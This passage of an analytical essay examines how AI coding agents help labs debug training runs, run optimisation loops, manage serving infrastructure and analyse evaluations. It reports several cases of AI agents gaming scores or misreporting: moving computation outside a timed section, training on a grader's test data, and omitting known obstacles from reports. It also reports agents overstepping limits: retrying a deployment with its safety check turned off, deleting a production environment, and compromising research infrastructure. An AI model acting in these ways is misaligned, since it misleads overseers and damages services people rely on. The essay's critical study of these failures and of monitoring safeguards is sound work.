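of the comparisons. With detours at half of the moments, this comes to 42%. The model would win more than half only if detours made up over 68% of the moments, and a researcher who went wrong that often would have other problems. This is a rough calculation, since the 20% is a figure for the models in general and many real moments are neither detours nor strong. But it shows why a lab should not read the 64% as permission to let the model choose every step.

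The comparison between the two models is more reliable, because both were tested on the same 129 moments. With that sample size, each score has a margin of error of about eight or nine percentage points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. It may be exaggerated, because the researchers were already working with Claude when they went off course. In January they may well have been using Opus 4.5, which could have contributed to some of the detours.

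The 127 strong moments do help to answer a different worry, that a Claude judge simply prefers whatever another Claude writes. A judge like that would not have sided against the models so often. (Anthropic included them for this reason.)

The results suggest that an agent could be useful for second opinions. A researcher who gets a suggestion at every step will sometimes avoid a detour, and can ignore the bad suggestions if she can tell them from the good ones. But when she chooses, she doesn't know whether she is about to go wrong, and the model can't predict it either.

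### How debugging goes wrong

An agent can suppress an error without fixing its cause. Suppose a faulty GPU occasionally produces a NaN, which crashes the run. The quickest fix is a line of code that skips any batch containing a NaN. The crashes stop and the graphs look fine, but the GPU keeps producing errors, some of which are not NaNs and get into the weights.

People do this too. Meta's engineers traced their 37 numerical interruptions to seven servers, about five interruptions each. That is roughly what one would expect if they usually responded to a crash by restarting the job without finding the cause, leaving the faulty server in the cluster.

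A reviewer can catch a repair of this kind if the agent's report mentions it, but OpenAI's tests give some reason for concern that it may not. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's November disclosure that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller model Sol were more likely than the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. An engineer who approves a repair after reading only "the crash is fixed" has not meaningfully approved the skipped batches.

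The more obvious danger is that the model misdiagnoses a fault. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 6% of OpenAI-Proof Q&A, a test built from problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects, according to OwnYourAI's summary of the system card. The test leaves out easier faults, and engineers working on the real run may have given the model hints that were missing from the test. Still, the result suggests that Codex's first explanation of the hardest problems was nearly always wrong or incomplete.

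A wrong diagnosis does more harm the longer it takes to disprove. In the debugging-flag case, a wrong guess would have wasted only a few minutes, because the jobs would have kept crashing. If the loss is slightly too high, testing a fix may take days and still give an ambiguous result, so a plausible but false explanation can go undetected for a long time. Checking also takes up time that the agent was meant to save. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

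Even a correct repair can leave a team worse off if nobody understands it. One Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why", and then realising that they had lost track of their own work. MiniMax has gone further than most in leaving code to a model. M2.7 built a research harness that contains no code written by people, and the technical report lists "safety guardrails" and evaluation infrastructure among the harness's functions. If MiniMax's engineers have not read that code closely, nobody understands the limits on what the agent may do to a training run.

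In all of these failures, the agents were trying to repair something. The July 2026 incident, in which agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure and the company shut down a training service, was different. *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, carried out cyberattack* (Gokmen, 2026) reports that those models were undergoing a security evaluation, not debugging.

### Fewer questions for colleagues

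OpenAI has one piece of evidence about everyday debugging that does not depend on estimates of time saved. In September, it published a graph showing a decline in new posts per day in an internal channel where its researchers ask other teams for technical help. Several teams also used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them to spend the time improving its systems. Over the same months, researchers used agents much more for technical help and for monitoring runs.

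I find this more persuasive than most of the figures in the labs' accounts. Researchers want their broken experiments to work, so they would presumably have kept asking their colleagues if the agents had been useless. They were not running fewer experiments either, since the number per active experimenter reached a record in August. OpenAI adds that, as far as it knows, the questions did not move to another channel where people answer them.

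They may have moved to private messages, which would not appear in the graph. Better documentation or more reliable systems could also have reduced the need to ask. A researcher who believes an agent's wrong answer also stops asking in the channel, just like one who gets a right answer.

Engineers may also learn less about each other's work when they stop asking each other questions. Another Anthropic employee said that work used to depend on small favours, such as helping someone to get a script running, and that each one created a little "mutual awareness". When one engineer explains a fault to another in a shared channel, other people can learn from it, but if an agent explains it in a private session, the next team with the same fault may have to start again.

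## Improving software by repeated changes and tests

Agents also try to make working software faster or more capable. Unlike debugging a training run, which can stop once the fault is gone, this work has no natural end. If a program can score each new version automatically, an agent can try hundreds of changes without waiting for a person to judge them.

### The loop

In its simplest form, the procedure has five steps:

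1. Score the starting code and save it as the current best.
2. Give the model the current best and the results of earlier attempts, and ask for a change.
3. Run the changed code through any correctness checks and score it.
4. If it passes and scores higher, save it as the new best. Otherwise, revert the change.
5. Return to step 2 until the budget runs out.

A long loop may contain very few improvements. *RewardHarness* (2026) describes 77 rounds of changes to a library of skills and tools, in which the software kept a new version only if that version raised accuracy on a validation set. These improvements came only in rounds 5–7, round 10 and rounds 58–60. The best version came late in the run, after the model replaced a bloated library with a smaller one.

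Step 4 can be too strict, because a change that lowers the score may lead to something better. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, therefore stores many programs in a database. Each round starts from one stored program and shows the model others for inspiration (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEvolve*). Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast model, proposes many changes, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally proposes better ones. When the team instead gave the models the same initial program every time, the results were worse on both mathematical problems it tried.

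### MiniMax's 100 rounds

MiniMax used the simple keep-or-revert version to have M2.7 work on an internal harness for programming tasks. In each round, M2.7 read the records of failed tasks, planned a change, edited the harness, ran the evaluations, compared the results and decided whether to keep the change. It did this for more than 100 rounds without human involvement, and MiniMax reports a 30% performance improvement on its internal evaluation sets.

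M2.7 searched for the best combination of three sampling parameters, the settings that control how a model picks each token. Temperature affects how often the model picks an unlikely token, and the frequency and presence penalties discourage it from repeating itself. M2.7 also wrote more specific workflow guidelines for the model inside the harness and added loop detection, which catches an agent that keeps repeating the same steps.

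This run changed the harness but not the weights, so anyone who runs the same weights in a different harness will not get the benefit unless they copy the changes. MiniMax's best-known public scores therefore cannot be used to confirm the gain. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* reports that the company tested M2.7 on SWE-bench Pro and three other programming benchmarks in Anthropic's Claude Code, not in its own harness.

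The underlying model also limits how much harness changes can achieve. *MOSS* (2026) describes an agent system that rewrites its own source code in a loop, which stops if the model has reached its limit.

The 30% gain is hard to interpret because MiniMax does not disclose the starting score, the number of tasks, or whether the gain is relative. If the harness started at 40%, for example, a relative gain of 30% would bring it to 52%, while a gain of 30 percentage points would bring it to 70%. MiniMax also does not say whether it held back any tasks for a final test. It says elsewhere in the announcement that its harness builds evaluation sets for internal tasks by itself, so a model may have helped write the test used to measure the gain.

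At least the starting score should be easy to supply, because a loop needs one to determine whether to keep its first change. MOSS measures a baseline before the first change and compares every later version with it. Raschka still finds the MiniMax run noteworthy because M2.7 was improving infrastructure that later runs would use.

### Loops scored by running time

Running time is easier to interpret than a score on an internal test, and AlphaEvolve used it as the measure when speeding up the training of Gemini, Google's main family of language models. Training involves multiplying very large matrices, and software splits each multiplication into smaller blocks called tiles. The best tile size depends on the chip and the shape of the matrices. Engineers either search for a good size whenever the shape changes or write a general rule by hand, which is difficult.

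Novikov and colleagues had AlphaEvolve write the rule for choosing tile size in one important kernel, and timed each candidate on Google's own TPU chips. Tile size does not affect the calculation itself, so a bad rule could slow the kernel but not make its results wrong. The team collected matrix shapes from people who used the kernel, let AlphaEvolve optimise for half of them, and kept the other half to test whether the rule worked on other shapes. The resulting rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

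Amdahl's law explains the difference between the two percentages. If the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast, it takes about 19% less time. For this to save 1% of the whole run, the kernel must originally have taken up roughly 5% of it, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. One per cent of a large training run is still a lot of computing time, and Google can use the rule again in later runs.

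The saving in engineers' time is less certain. Novikov and colleagues write that AlphaEvolve cut the work from several months to days, but Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement from two days earlier, says the work had taken weeks. Some discoveries also saved less than they might appear to. For example, AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in a circuit for a future TPU, but other design software independently found them at a later stage.

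A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing TPUs. According to the update, the system had also found better rules for what to keep in a cache, in two days instead of months, and the payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training.

Anthropic reports far larger gains. With each release, it gives the new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview lists speedups of 16.5 times for Opus 4.5, 34 times for Opus 4.6 and 52 times for Mythos Preview, which was tested in April 2026. Data Science Dojo reports a speedup of almost 70 times for the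 later Mythos 5.

Anthropic warns against reading these as real training speedups, because the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. AlphaEvolve, by contrast, started from a rule that experts had already designed for a kernel in serious use. Claude could make Anthropic's real training code 52 times faster only if that code were very inefficient to begin with.

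Comparing the models with each other is more useful than comparing them with people, since the models all took the same test. The human comparison is harder to interpret because it depends on how long the person works. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup, but someone with a whole week would presumably get further.

A model can also get a better time without making the program faster. In some attempts, Mythos Preview found that the program called one function outside the timed section. It moved all the relevant computation into that function, so the timed section only looked up the answer. A loop with no other checks would have kept this change because its score was excellent. Anthropic's software flagged such attempts, and the company excluded them from the results. People also checked every top-scoring attempt.

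### Why the best score is too high

In a separate task, Mythos Preview finished optimising the speed of some code, then ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code. The typical time was about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded one run of 7.473 microseconds as "NEW BEST". In its notes, it described the method as "same code, lucky measurement".

The lucky run was only 1.4% faster than usual, so luck of this kind could not explain a fifty-fold speedup. Pass rates on a set of tasks are much noisier. Suppose a harness has a true pass rate of 50% and a test contains 200 tasks, with each result as random as a coin flip. The standard error, which measures how far a score typically lands from the true rate, is

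$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} \approx 0.035$$

or 3.5 percentage points. Now suppose that a model makes 100 changes, all of them worthless, and scores each one in an independent run. The highest of 100 such scores will be about 2.5 standard errors above the true rate on average. The best change will therefore appear to be about 9 points better, at 59%, although it does nothing. As a relative gain, this is 18%.

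A keep-or-revert loop makes this mistake automatically. It keeps a change only if the score beats the previous record, so its final record is the luckiest score of all. The size of the illusion depends on the number of tasks and the number of attempts:

| Tasks in the test | Standard error | Apparent gain, best of 10 worthless changes | Apparent gain, best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 11 points | 18 points |
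| 200 | 3.5 points | 5 points | 9 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 2 points | 4 points |

MiniMax didn't report the size of its test, so nobody outside the company can estimate how much of its gain is real. If its harness started at 50% and the 30% improvement is relative, the gain was 15 points. Luck alone would be unlikely to produce that much with 200 tasks, but easily could with 50. Some of the gain is probably real either way, because agents do get stuck in loops and detecting them should help.

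The table assumes independent runs, and real runs are usually correlated, because each version attempts the same tasks with the same model. Some tasks are so easy that every version passes, and others so hard that every version fails. If the errors in any two scores have a correlation of *ρ*, the apparent gain shrinks by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, the 9 points fall to about 6, and with 0.9 they fall to about 3. If every task gave the same result each time, all 100 worthless changes would get the same score and none would win by luck. That score could still be a poor guide to how the harness would do on other tasks, because the test might happen to contain unusually easy ones.

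Teams can use the correlation by comparing two versions task by task and ignoring the tasks on which they agree. *EvolveNet* (2026) does this for a harness that answers database questions. The improved harness scored 72.7% and the original 62.7%. The improved harness won on 23 tasks where the original failed and lost on 8 where the original succeeded. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. The improved harness also beat a simpler method by 0.7 points, but with 10 wins and 9 losses, which the paper rightly calls a near-tie.

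### Repeat runs and held-out tasks

The simplest way to reduce the effect of luck is to run each version several times. If the results are independent, four runs per version halve the standard error, and the best of 100 worthless changes appears about 4 points better instead of 9. However, testing 100 versions then takes 80,000 attempts at a task instead of 20,000. It takes fewer attempts to run every version once, then give only the winner a fresh set of runs and ignore its original score. A worthless change will then fall back to about 50%, because nobody selected the new runs for being good. MiniMax averaged its results on the four programming benchmarks over four trials, but it does not say whether M2.7 repeated any measurements during its 100 rounds.

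It also helps to look at the whole series of scores instead of the highest one, because a trend is less sensitive to one lucky run. *Sports Agent* (2026) reports the scores of 30 successive versions of a harness on one fixed test. The scores rose and fell, partly because an update that fixed one kind of failure could make the harness worse at something else, but the overall trend was upward and the last version scored within half a point of the highest score.

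Repeat runs cannot correct for overfitting, in which a change helps only with the tasks in the test. M2.7 read the records of its failures before each change, so it could have written a guideline that solved one particular task every time but was useless for any other. Repeat runs would confirm the higher score without revealing that the guideline didn't help with other tasks.

To detect this, a team needs held-out tasks that neither the model nor the loop has used. *Procedural Graphs* (2026) reports separate training, validation and test results for a ten-round loop that improved an agent acting as a company's chief financial officer. The loop used the validation results to decide which changes to keep. On the separate test, the share of simulations in which the company survived to the end rose from 0% to 85%, which is much better evidence than the same rise on the validation set would have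 been. MiniMax also separated validation from testing when M2.7 entered machine-learning competitions. It chose each version by its validation score and reported that version's result on a separate test.

Held-out tasks become less reliable if a team checks them after every round and keeps the version that does best, because the team is again selecting for luck. The agent must also be unable to access these tasks. In another of Anthropic's tests, on forecasting, Mythos Preview found the test data that the grader was using and trained its forecasting model on it.

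## Managing deployment

Engineers can test a faster kernel or a better harness at their own pace, but once the public is using it, they have to keep it working while traffic varies and colleagues change other parts of the system. A coding agent is harder to serve than a chatbot because one user request may lead to dozens of calls to the model.

### What the model receives

Before each call, the harness assembles the context, which is everything the model gets as input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex does this. The input starts with a system message, definitions of the available tools and general instructions. Rules on what the agent may do without asking come next, followed by details of the user's computer and then the user's request. The harness adds each tool result to the end and sends the whole context again.

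Suppose a model is called 30 times, and each call repeats all the earlier input. If the first call has 10,000 tokens of input and each later call adds 2,000, the model receives 1.17 million tokens in total, of which only 68,000 are new.

Servers avoid most of the repeated work with a cache. A model computes intermediate results for each token it reads, and these depend only on that token and the ones before it. The server can store the results and reuse them on the next call if the new input begins with exactly the same tokens. A change near the start makes all the stored results after it unusable, so Codex avoids editing earlier messages. For example, if the user moves to a different folder, the harness adds a message about the new folder and leaves the earlier message unchanged.

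The hit rate is the share of input tokens that the server finds in the cache. In the example above, perfect caching would give a hit rate of 94%. Real agents can reach that level. *TokTier* (2026) cites a rate of 94.2% for a public collection of coding-agent sessions.

### What a cache hit saves

*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) puts the discount on cached input at up to 90%. If cached input costs a tenth of fresh input and the hit rate is *h*, the average cost of input, as a share of the full price, is

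$$0.1h + (1-h) = 1 - 0.9h$$

This comes to 0.46 at a hit rate of 60% and 0.19 at 90%, so input costs 59% less at the higher rate. Each further percentage point saves a larger percentage of the input cost. Going from 60% to 65% saves about 10%, while going from 90% to 95% saves about 24%.

The total bill falls by a smaller percentage than the input cost, because output tokens are still charged at full price. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists prices of $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens. If each of the 30 calls in the example also produced 500 output tokens, raising the hit rate from 60% to 90% would cut the bill from $3.14 to $1.56. Input would still make up most of the bill, as it usually does with coding agents. *TraceLab* (2026), an analysis of coding-agent workloads, reports long contexts and short outputs.

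Hit rates vary a lot within a single session. Vaughan (2026), in *Agentic Coding in the Wild*, summarises a Microsoft Research study of 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant, from one week in June 2026. The last column applies the formula to its averages:

| Call | Hit rate | Input cost, as a share of the full price |
|---|---|---|
| First after a message from the user | about 45% | 0.60 |
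| Second | about 86% | 0.23 |
| Third and later | 92–94% | 0.15–0.17 |
| First after a switch to another model | 8% | 0.93 |

The rate also falls by a median of 66 points after compaction, in which the harness replaces a long conversation with a summary to free up space. A low overall rate can therefore occur without a fault, for example when users take longer breaks and the server discards their stored results before they return. Agents are suited to the tedious work of finding a fault, which involves comparing similar cases across a huge number of sessions and then working out which piece of code changed the start of the input.

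### OpenAI's examples from February

Around the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI gave Codex jobs that included finding the cause of low cache hit rates. OpenAI does not describe the cause, but an earlier Codex bug shows that a small mistake can be enough. Codex kept its list of outside tools in a data structure that does not preserve order, so the tools could appear in a different order on each turn. When the order changed, the model could still use every tool, but the start of the input was different, which made the cache useless. OpenAI's *Fix cache hit rate by making MCP tools order deterministic* fixed the bug by sorting the tools by name.

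Codex also found "context rendering bugs", a term OpenAI does not define. It probably refers to faults in how the stored conversation is turned into the text the model receives, not in how it appears on the user's screen. Such a fault can easily be mistaken for a weakness in the model. For example, if the harness drops a test result, the model may rerun the test or guess the result, which makes it look forgetful to the user.

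The third job was to optimise and adapt the harness for the new model, since one that suited the old model may no longer be suitable. Anthropic also adjusts Claude Code before each model release. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives the example of Opus 4.7, which tended to write much more than its predecessor.

A Codex model was already helping to manage Codex's deployment months before the model that OpenAI called its first to be instrumental in creating itself. In October 2025, after users complained that Codex had got worse, a team at OpenAI spent a week looking for the reason. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) credits Codex with helping throughout, including with data analysis and running evaluations. The team found no single large fault, but it found that some older hardware gave slightly worse results and removed that hardware. It also found a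 bug that had made the model switch languages mid-sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

### Writing a scaling rule or making the decision

Unlike the others, OpenAI's remaining example involves changing a live service. OpenAI wrote that during the launch, GPT-5.3-Codex was "dynamically scaling GPU clusters to adjust to traffic surges and keeping latency stable". Latency is the time users wait for a reply. It rises when there are too few GPUs, because requests queue, while running too many GPUs wastes money.

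Ordinary software can use a fixed rule to decide how many GPUs to run. If one group of GPUs handles 100 requests a second and engineers want to keep a fifth of the capacity in reserve, 8,000 requests a second require 100 groups, and 12,000 require 150. A model could write that rule, and an engineer could check it against last month's traffic before installing it. The software would then apply the rule without the model. Alternatively, the model could monitor traffic during the launch and decide each time how many GPUs to add.

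Until April, OpenAI split the requests on each accelerator (a GPU or similar chip) into a fixed number of chunks, which did not suit every pattern of traffic. For GPT-5.5, Codex analysed several weeks of traffic and wrote new rules for dividing up the work. OpenAI reports that this made token generation more than 20% faster.

The February wording suggests that the model made live decisions, but it would also fit a model that wrote or adjusted rules for ordinary software to apply. If GPT-5.3-Codex did make the decisions, the important details are missing: how many GPUs it could add or remove, whether an engineer had to approve each change, and what took over if the model stopped responding. A fallback matters because a model that manages its own servers may fail along with them. According to the introduction to his talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic,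 has to fix Claude without its help when it goes down.

Live judgement would be most valuable when a surge in requests comes from a fault rather than real demand. In one outage, according to OpenAI, a new caching path for configuration settings caused logins to fail, and users' software kept retrying, which put even more load on other services. A rule based on request counts would respond by adding machines, which would not fix the logins.

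But models make this mistake too. Palcuie told the audience that Claude had misdiagnosed a broken cache as a shortage of capacity, according to a summary on daily.dev. The error is understandable, because a broken cache would look the same as a surge in traffic on most graphs. If the hit rate falls from 90% to zero, the formula above gives 1 instead of 0.19, so the servers have roughly five times as much input to process with no increase in users. An agent with permission to add GPUs might hide the fault for hours at great expense.

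### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of serving

OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (July 2026) describes several kinds of work by GPT-5.6 Sol, then the company's flagship model. Sol rewrote the kernels that do the model's arithmetic on the servers. Together with its other kernel improvements, this reduced the total cost of serving by 20%.

Sol also worked on speculative decoding, in which a small "draft" model proposes several tokens and the main model checks them all at once, which is faster than producing them one by one. Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the size and structure of its draft model. It then started the draft model's training and stepped in when hardware failed or the training became unstable. OpenAI reports that the efficiency of token generation rose by more than 15%. It adds that better load balancing, which Sol helped with,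 "dramatically" reduced costs, but gives no figure.

Software can check much of this work automatically. OpenAI used a program called FpSan to help confirm that Sol's kernels were correct. The main model checks a draft model's proposals, so bad ones mostly waste time and do not reach the user. Serving code as a whole is harder, and in November OpenAI reported that agents working autonomously succeeded at it only 25% of the time.

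OpenAI described Sol as rewriting the kernels "autonomously". A day later, OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) placed the same work "within a human-led process" and said the kernels "helped" to reduce costs by 20%, which leaves open whether other changes contributed. The later account also fits better with OpenAI's preview of Ultrafast, a faster way of running Sol, which says engineers "remain responsible for judgment and deployment". Sol could have written the kernels by itself without deciding whether to deploy them.

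In July, OpenAI cut the price of Luna, a smaller model, by 80% and that of the mid-sized Terra by 20%, but left Sol's standard price unchanged. It attributed the cuts to years of improvements in how it builds and serves models, so the cuts do not show how much Sol contributed.

### Recovering from incidents

MiniMax reports that using its M2.7 model has "on multiple occasions" cut recovery from live incidents to under three minutes. After an alert, MiniMax says, the model can compare the time of the fault with the times of recent software changes, analyse a sample of requests, form a hypothesis and query the database to test it. In MiniMax's example, the cause is a missing index, without which the database has to read far more records than necessary. M2.7 builds the index without blocking other users, then submits a merge request for the permanent repair.

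The order of those last two steps matters because the live database changes before anyone has a merge request to review. That may be reasonable for an index, which engineers can remove without losing data, but it would be reckless for a change that deletes records. Three minutes also leaves little time for anyone to question the diagnosis. MiniMax doesn't say how many incidents M2.7 handled, how long the others took or how often its first repair was wrong, so it's unclear whether that speed is typical.

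Comparing a fault with recent changes often reveals the cause. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer recalls a message at 10pm that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. Claude found that they had disappeared that morning, when someone turned on a feature flag, a switch for part of the software. The method fails when the latest change is unrelated to the fault. Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at searching logs, but his main complaint is that it confuses correlation with causation. In his abstract for QCon London (2026), he wrote that it sometimes finds the problem faster than a person and "sometimes feels like an overconfident junior".

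### Preventing incidents

Anthropic has also used Claude to fix faults that were annoying but not urgent. In April 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand in the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. That is about 1,000 working days, or a little over a day per fix, which is plausible for bugs in other people's code.

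Anthropic lists this as an example of work that would not otherwise have been done, so the benefit is a more reliable API rather than four years of saved labour. The size of the improvement depends on what share of all API errors belonged to this class. If the share was 10%, a thousandfold reduction in these errors would cut the total by about 10%.

Anthropic now has a Claude reviewer read every proposed change to its code. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its consumer service. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third would be useful. But the figure does not include false alarms. Suppose one change in 1,000 contains a bug that will cause an incident, and the reviewer also flags 5% of harmless changes. It would raise about 150 false alarms for each bug it caught, and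 engineers would soon start to ignore it.

### When a saving lowers quality

One bug that automated review missed came from an attempt to save money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. After an hour without activity, the user's stored results are no longer in the cache, so the server has to process the whole conversation again. On March 26, 2026, Anthropic introduced a change meant to delete old reasoning once at that point, so that the server would have less to process.

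Because of a bug, the software kept deleting Claude's reasoning on every later turn. Claude continued to work but increasingly lacked any record of why it had done things, and users complained that it was forgetful and repetitive. The change was meant to reduce costs, but it probably increased them, because the repeated deletions altered the input and caused cache misses. Anthropic believes these cache misses are why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

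The change had passed several human and automated reviews as well as automated tests. Anthropic does not say whether a person or Claude wrote it. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released the fix on April 10. It then gave the faulty code to newer and older versions of its reviewer. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code from other repositories, but Opus 4.6 did not. One bug is not enough to compare the two models, but it shows that a reviewer may need to see more than the changed lines.

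Two other changes lowered quality in the same weeks. Anthropic had reduced the default amount of reasoning to make replies faster, and had told the model to keep its answers short. Its usual tests showed no harm from the second change, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. Drops of that size are hard to detect. If a pass rate falls from 70% to 67%, a team needs about 3,800 tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance threshold. Live traffic includes enough tasks, but they don't come with correct answers to grade against.

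Users noticed the problem before Anthropic could reproduce it. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that the company also had trouble telling early complaints from normal variation in 2025, when infrastructure bugs made Claude's answers worse.

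An agent that optimises serving for cost and speed could make such changes far more often, unless it also had a sufficiently sensitive test of quality.

### Permissions and rollback

An AI agent that can change a live service can also take it down. This happened in December 2025 at Amazon, which develops AI models and runs a cloud business. The Financial Times' *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* reports that engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use to examine their costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour interruption. Engadget's *Anthropic releases safer Claude Code 'auto mode' to avoid mass file deletions* notes that Amazon blamed human error and pointed to the employee's broad permissions. However, those permissions are why the agent's decision could do so much damage.

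Anthropic keeps an internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* mentions an agent that attempted migrations, or structural changes, on a production database. Another agent's software deployment failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with the check turned off. A third, asked to cancel a user's job, picked the job with the closest name and tried to delete it.

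The simplest protection is to limit an agent's access. NVIDIA gives its Codex agents read-only permissions on production systems. Requiring a person to approve each action lets an agent do more, but Claude Code's users accept 93% of such requests, and Anthropic warns that people stop paying attention. Claude Code's auto mode has another model judge risky actions instead. By default, that model should block production deployments and changes to shared resources that the agent did not create. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total, the agent stops and a person takes over.

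In a test on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted, the system let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says auto mode should not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

Labs also try to limit the damage from changes that get through. For changes that might make Claude less capable, Anthropic now promises broader tests, a waiting period and a gradual release, and it wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public. Rolling back a bad change can be quick. In July 2025, OpenAI deployed faulty code to a cluster that mainly managed low-priority work but also ran part of the live service. It reversed the change, and the worst effects lasted about 35 minutes, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). An agent could easily make the same mistake if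 its instructions described the cluster only as low-priority. Reversing a code change is much easier than rebuilding a deleted environment, so deletions need approval even if a team lets an agent make other changes on its own.

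## Analysing evaluations and repairing the tests

Coding agents now help maintain the software that runs evaluations, grade the outputs and interpret the scores. Faulty software can fail a model that did the task correctly, and a poor grader can pass work that is wrong. An analyst can also draw the wrong conclusion from correct grades. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.79% on a 2025 mathematics competition for school pupils, but Anthropic suspected that some of the problems had been in its training data, so the score may overstate the model's mathematical ability.

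### The software that runs a test

The software used to run a model on a test, called a harness, can change the score as much as a new model does. Terminal-Bench 2.0 tests whether a model can finish realistic tasks by typing commands. Anthropic ran GPT-5.2-Codex on it with two harnesses. The model scored 57.5% with Terminus-2, a general harness, and 64.7% with OpenAI's own. Opus 4.6 scored 65.4% with Terminus-2, so it led by about eight points when both models used that harness and by less than one point when GPT-5.2-Codex used OpenAI's.

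An agent that repairs test software does much the same work as one that debugs a training run. It reads the records of failed attempts and might find that a container ran out of memory, or that the grader rejected a correct answer because of an extra space. It then fixes the fault and reruns the task.

A team that investigates only the failures will push the score up, even if every repair is correct. Suppose a model truly solves 60 of 100 tasks, but bugs in the software fail five correct solutions and pass five wrong ones. The errors cancel out, so the reported score is 60%. If an agent then investigates the failures and fixes the five unfair ones, the score rises to 65%. To avoid this, the team also has to examine some of the passes.

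Anthropic examined answers that had been marked correct on BrowseComp, OpenAI's test of finding specific, hard-to-find facts online. On March 6, 2026, a month after releasing Opus 4.6, it lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. An improved cheating-detection system had flagged three more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways, and Anthropic marked them wrong.

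When several agents worked together, the same system flagged 11 answers. This time Anthropic blocked the leaked material and reran the questions. The agents still got eight right, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

Each correction removed three answers and 0.24 points, which implies a test of about 1,250 questions. The two corrections followed different rules. Marking all 11 multi-agent answers wrong would have lowered that score by almost 0.9 points, and the model might have got some of the three single-agent questions right if Anthropic had rerun them. Anthropic also rechecked only the best single-agent setup, so its scores for the other setups may still include answers of this kind.

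The amounts are tiny. Anthropic does not say whether Claude helped with the repair, but it did publish what a reader needs to judge it: the old score, the new score, the reason for the change and the part it had not rechecked.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the alpha test

OpenAI's two detailed examples of AI analysis concern session logs from the alpha test of GPT-5.3-Codex, not a formal evaluation. In the first, a researcher wanted to know how much more work the new model did per turn. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote several simple classifiers using regular expressions (regexes), which search for patterns of characters such as "thanks" or "that's wrong". It used them to estimate how often the model asked for clarification, how often users reacted well or badly, and how much progress the model made. It ran the classifiers over all the session logs and produced a report. According to the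 report, users were happier and the model made more progress per turn while asking fewer questions.

Regexes take little enough compute to run on every session, they give the same count every time, and an engineer can read the pattern to see exactly what it matches. However, they match words regardless of meaning, so a pattern for positive reactions might count the sarcastic "great, you deleted my tests". They also miss users who write nothing, including satisfied users and angry ones who just close the window.

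A model may ask fewer clarifying questions because it understands the request or because it guesses, so the count is hard to interpret. The new model may also phrase its questions differently. If the old model tended to write "could you clarify" and the new one writes "I'll assume you mean the second file", a search pattern built around the first phrase will show an improvement whether or not the new model understands requests better. A measure of progress has a similar problem if it searches for statements such as "all tests pass", because the model wrote those statements itself.

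Measuring progress per turn can also mislead. Suppose the old model fixes one bug per turn in five minutes, and the new one fixes three per turn in twenty minutes. Progress per turn has tripled, but progress per hour has fallen from twelve bugs to nine.

OpenAI did not publish the patterns or say whether anyone checked their results against a sample of sessions read by people. The conclusion may well be right, since a model that needs less supervision would produce these counts, but so could a model that is only more confident and talks differently.

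In the second example, the alpha test produced many counter-intuitive results. A data scientist worked with GPT-5.3-Codex to build new data pipelines and richer charts than OpenAI's standard dashboards allowed. Codex then summarised the main findings from thousands of data points in under three minutes.

A strange result may reveal something new about the model, or it may come from a bug in the pipeline. In this case the same model helped to build the pipeline and explain its results, so it could have given a plausible explanation for a result caused by its own bug. The data scientist could guard against this by running a few sessions with known results through the pipeline, or by calculating one of the figures by hand.

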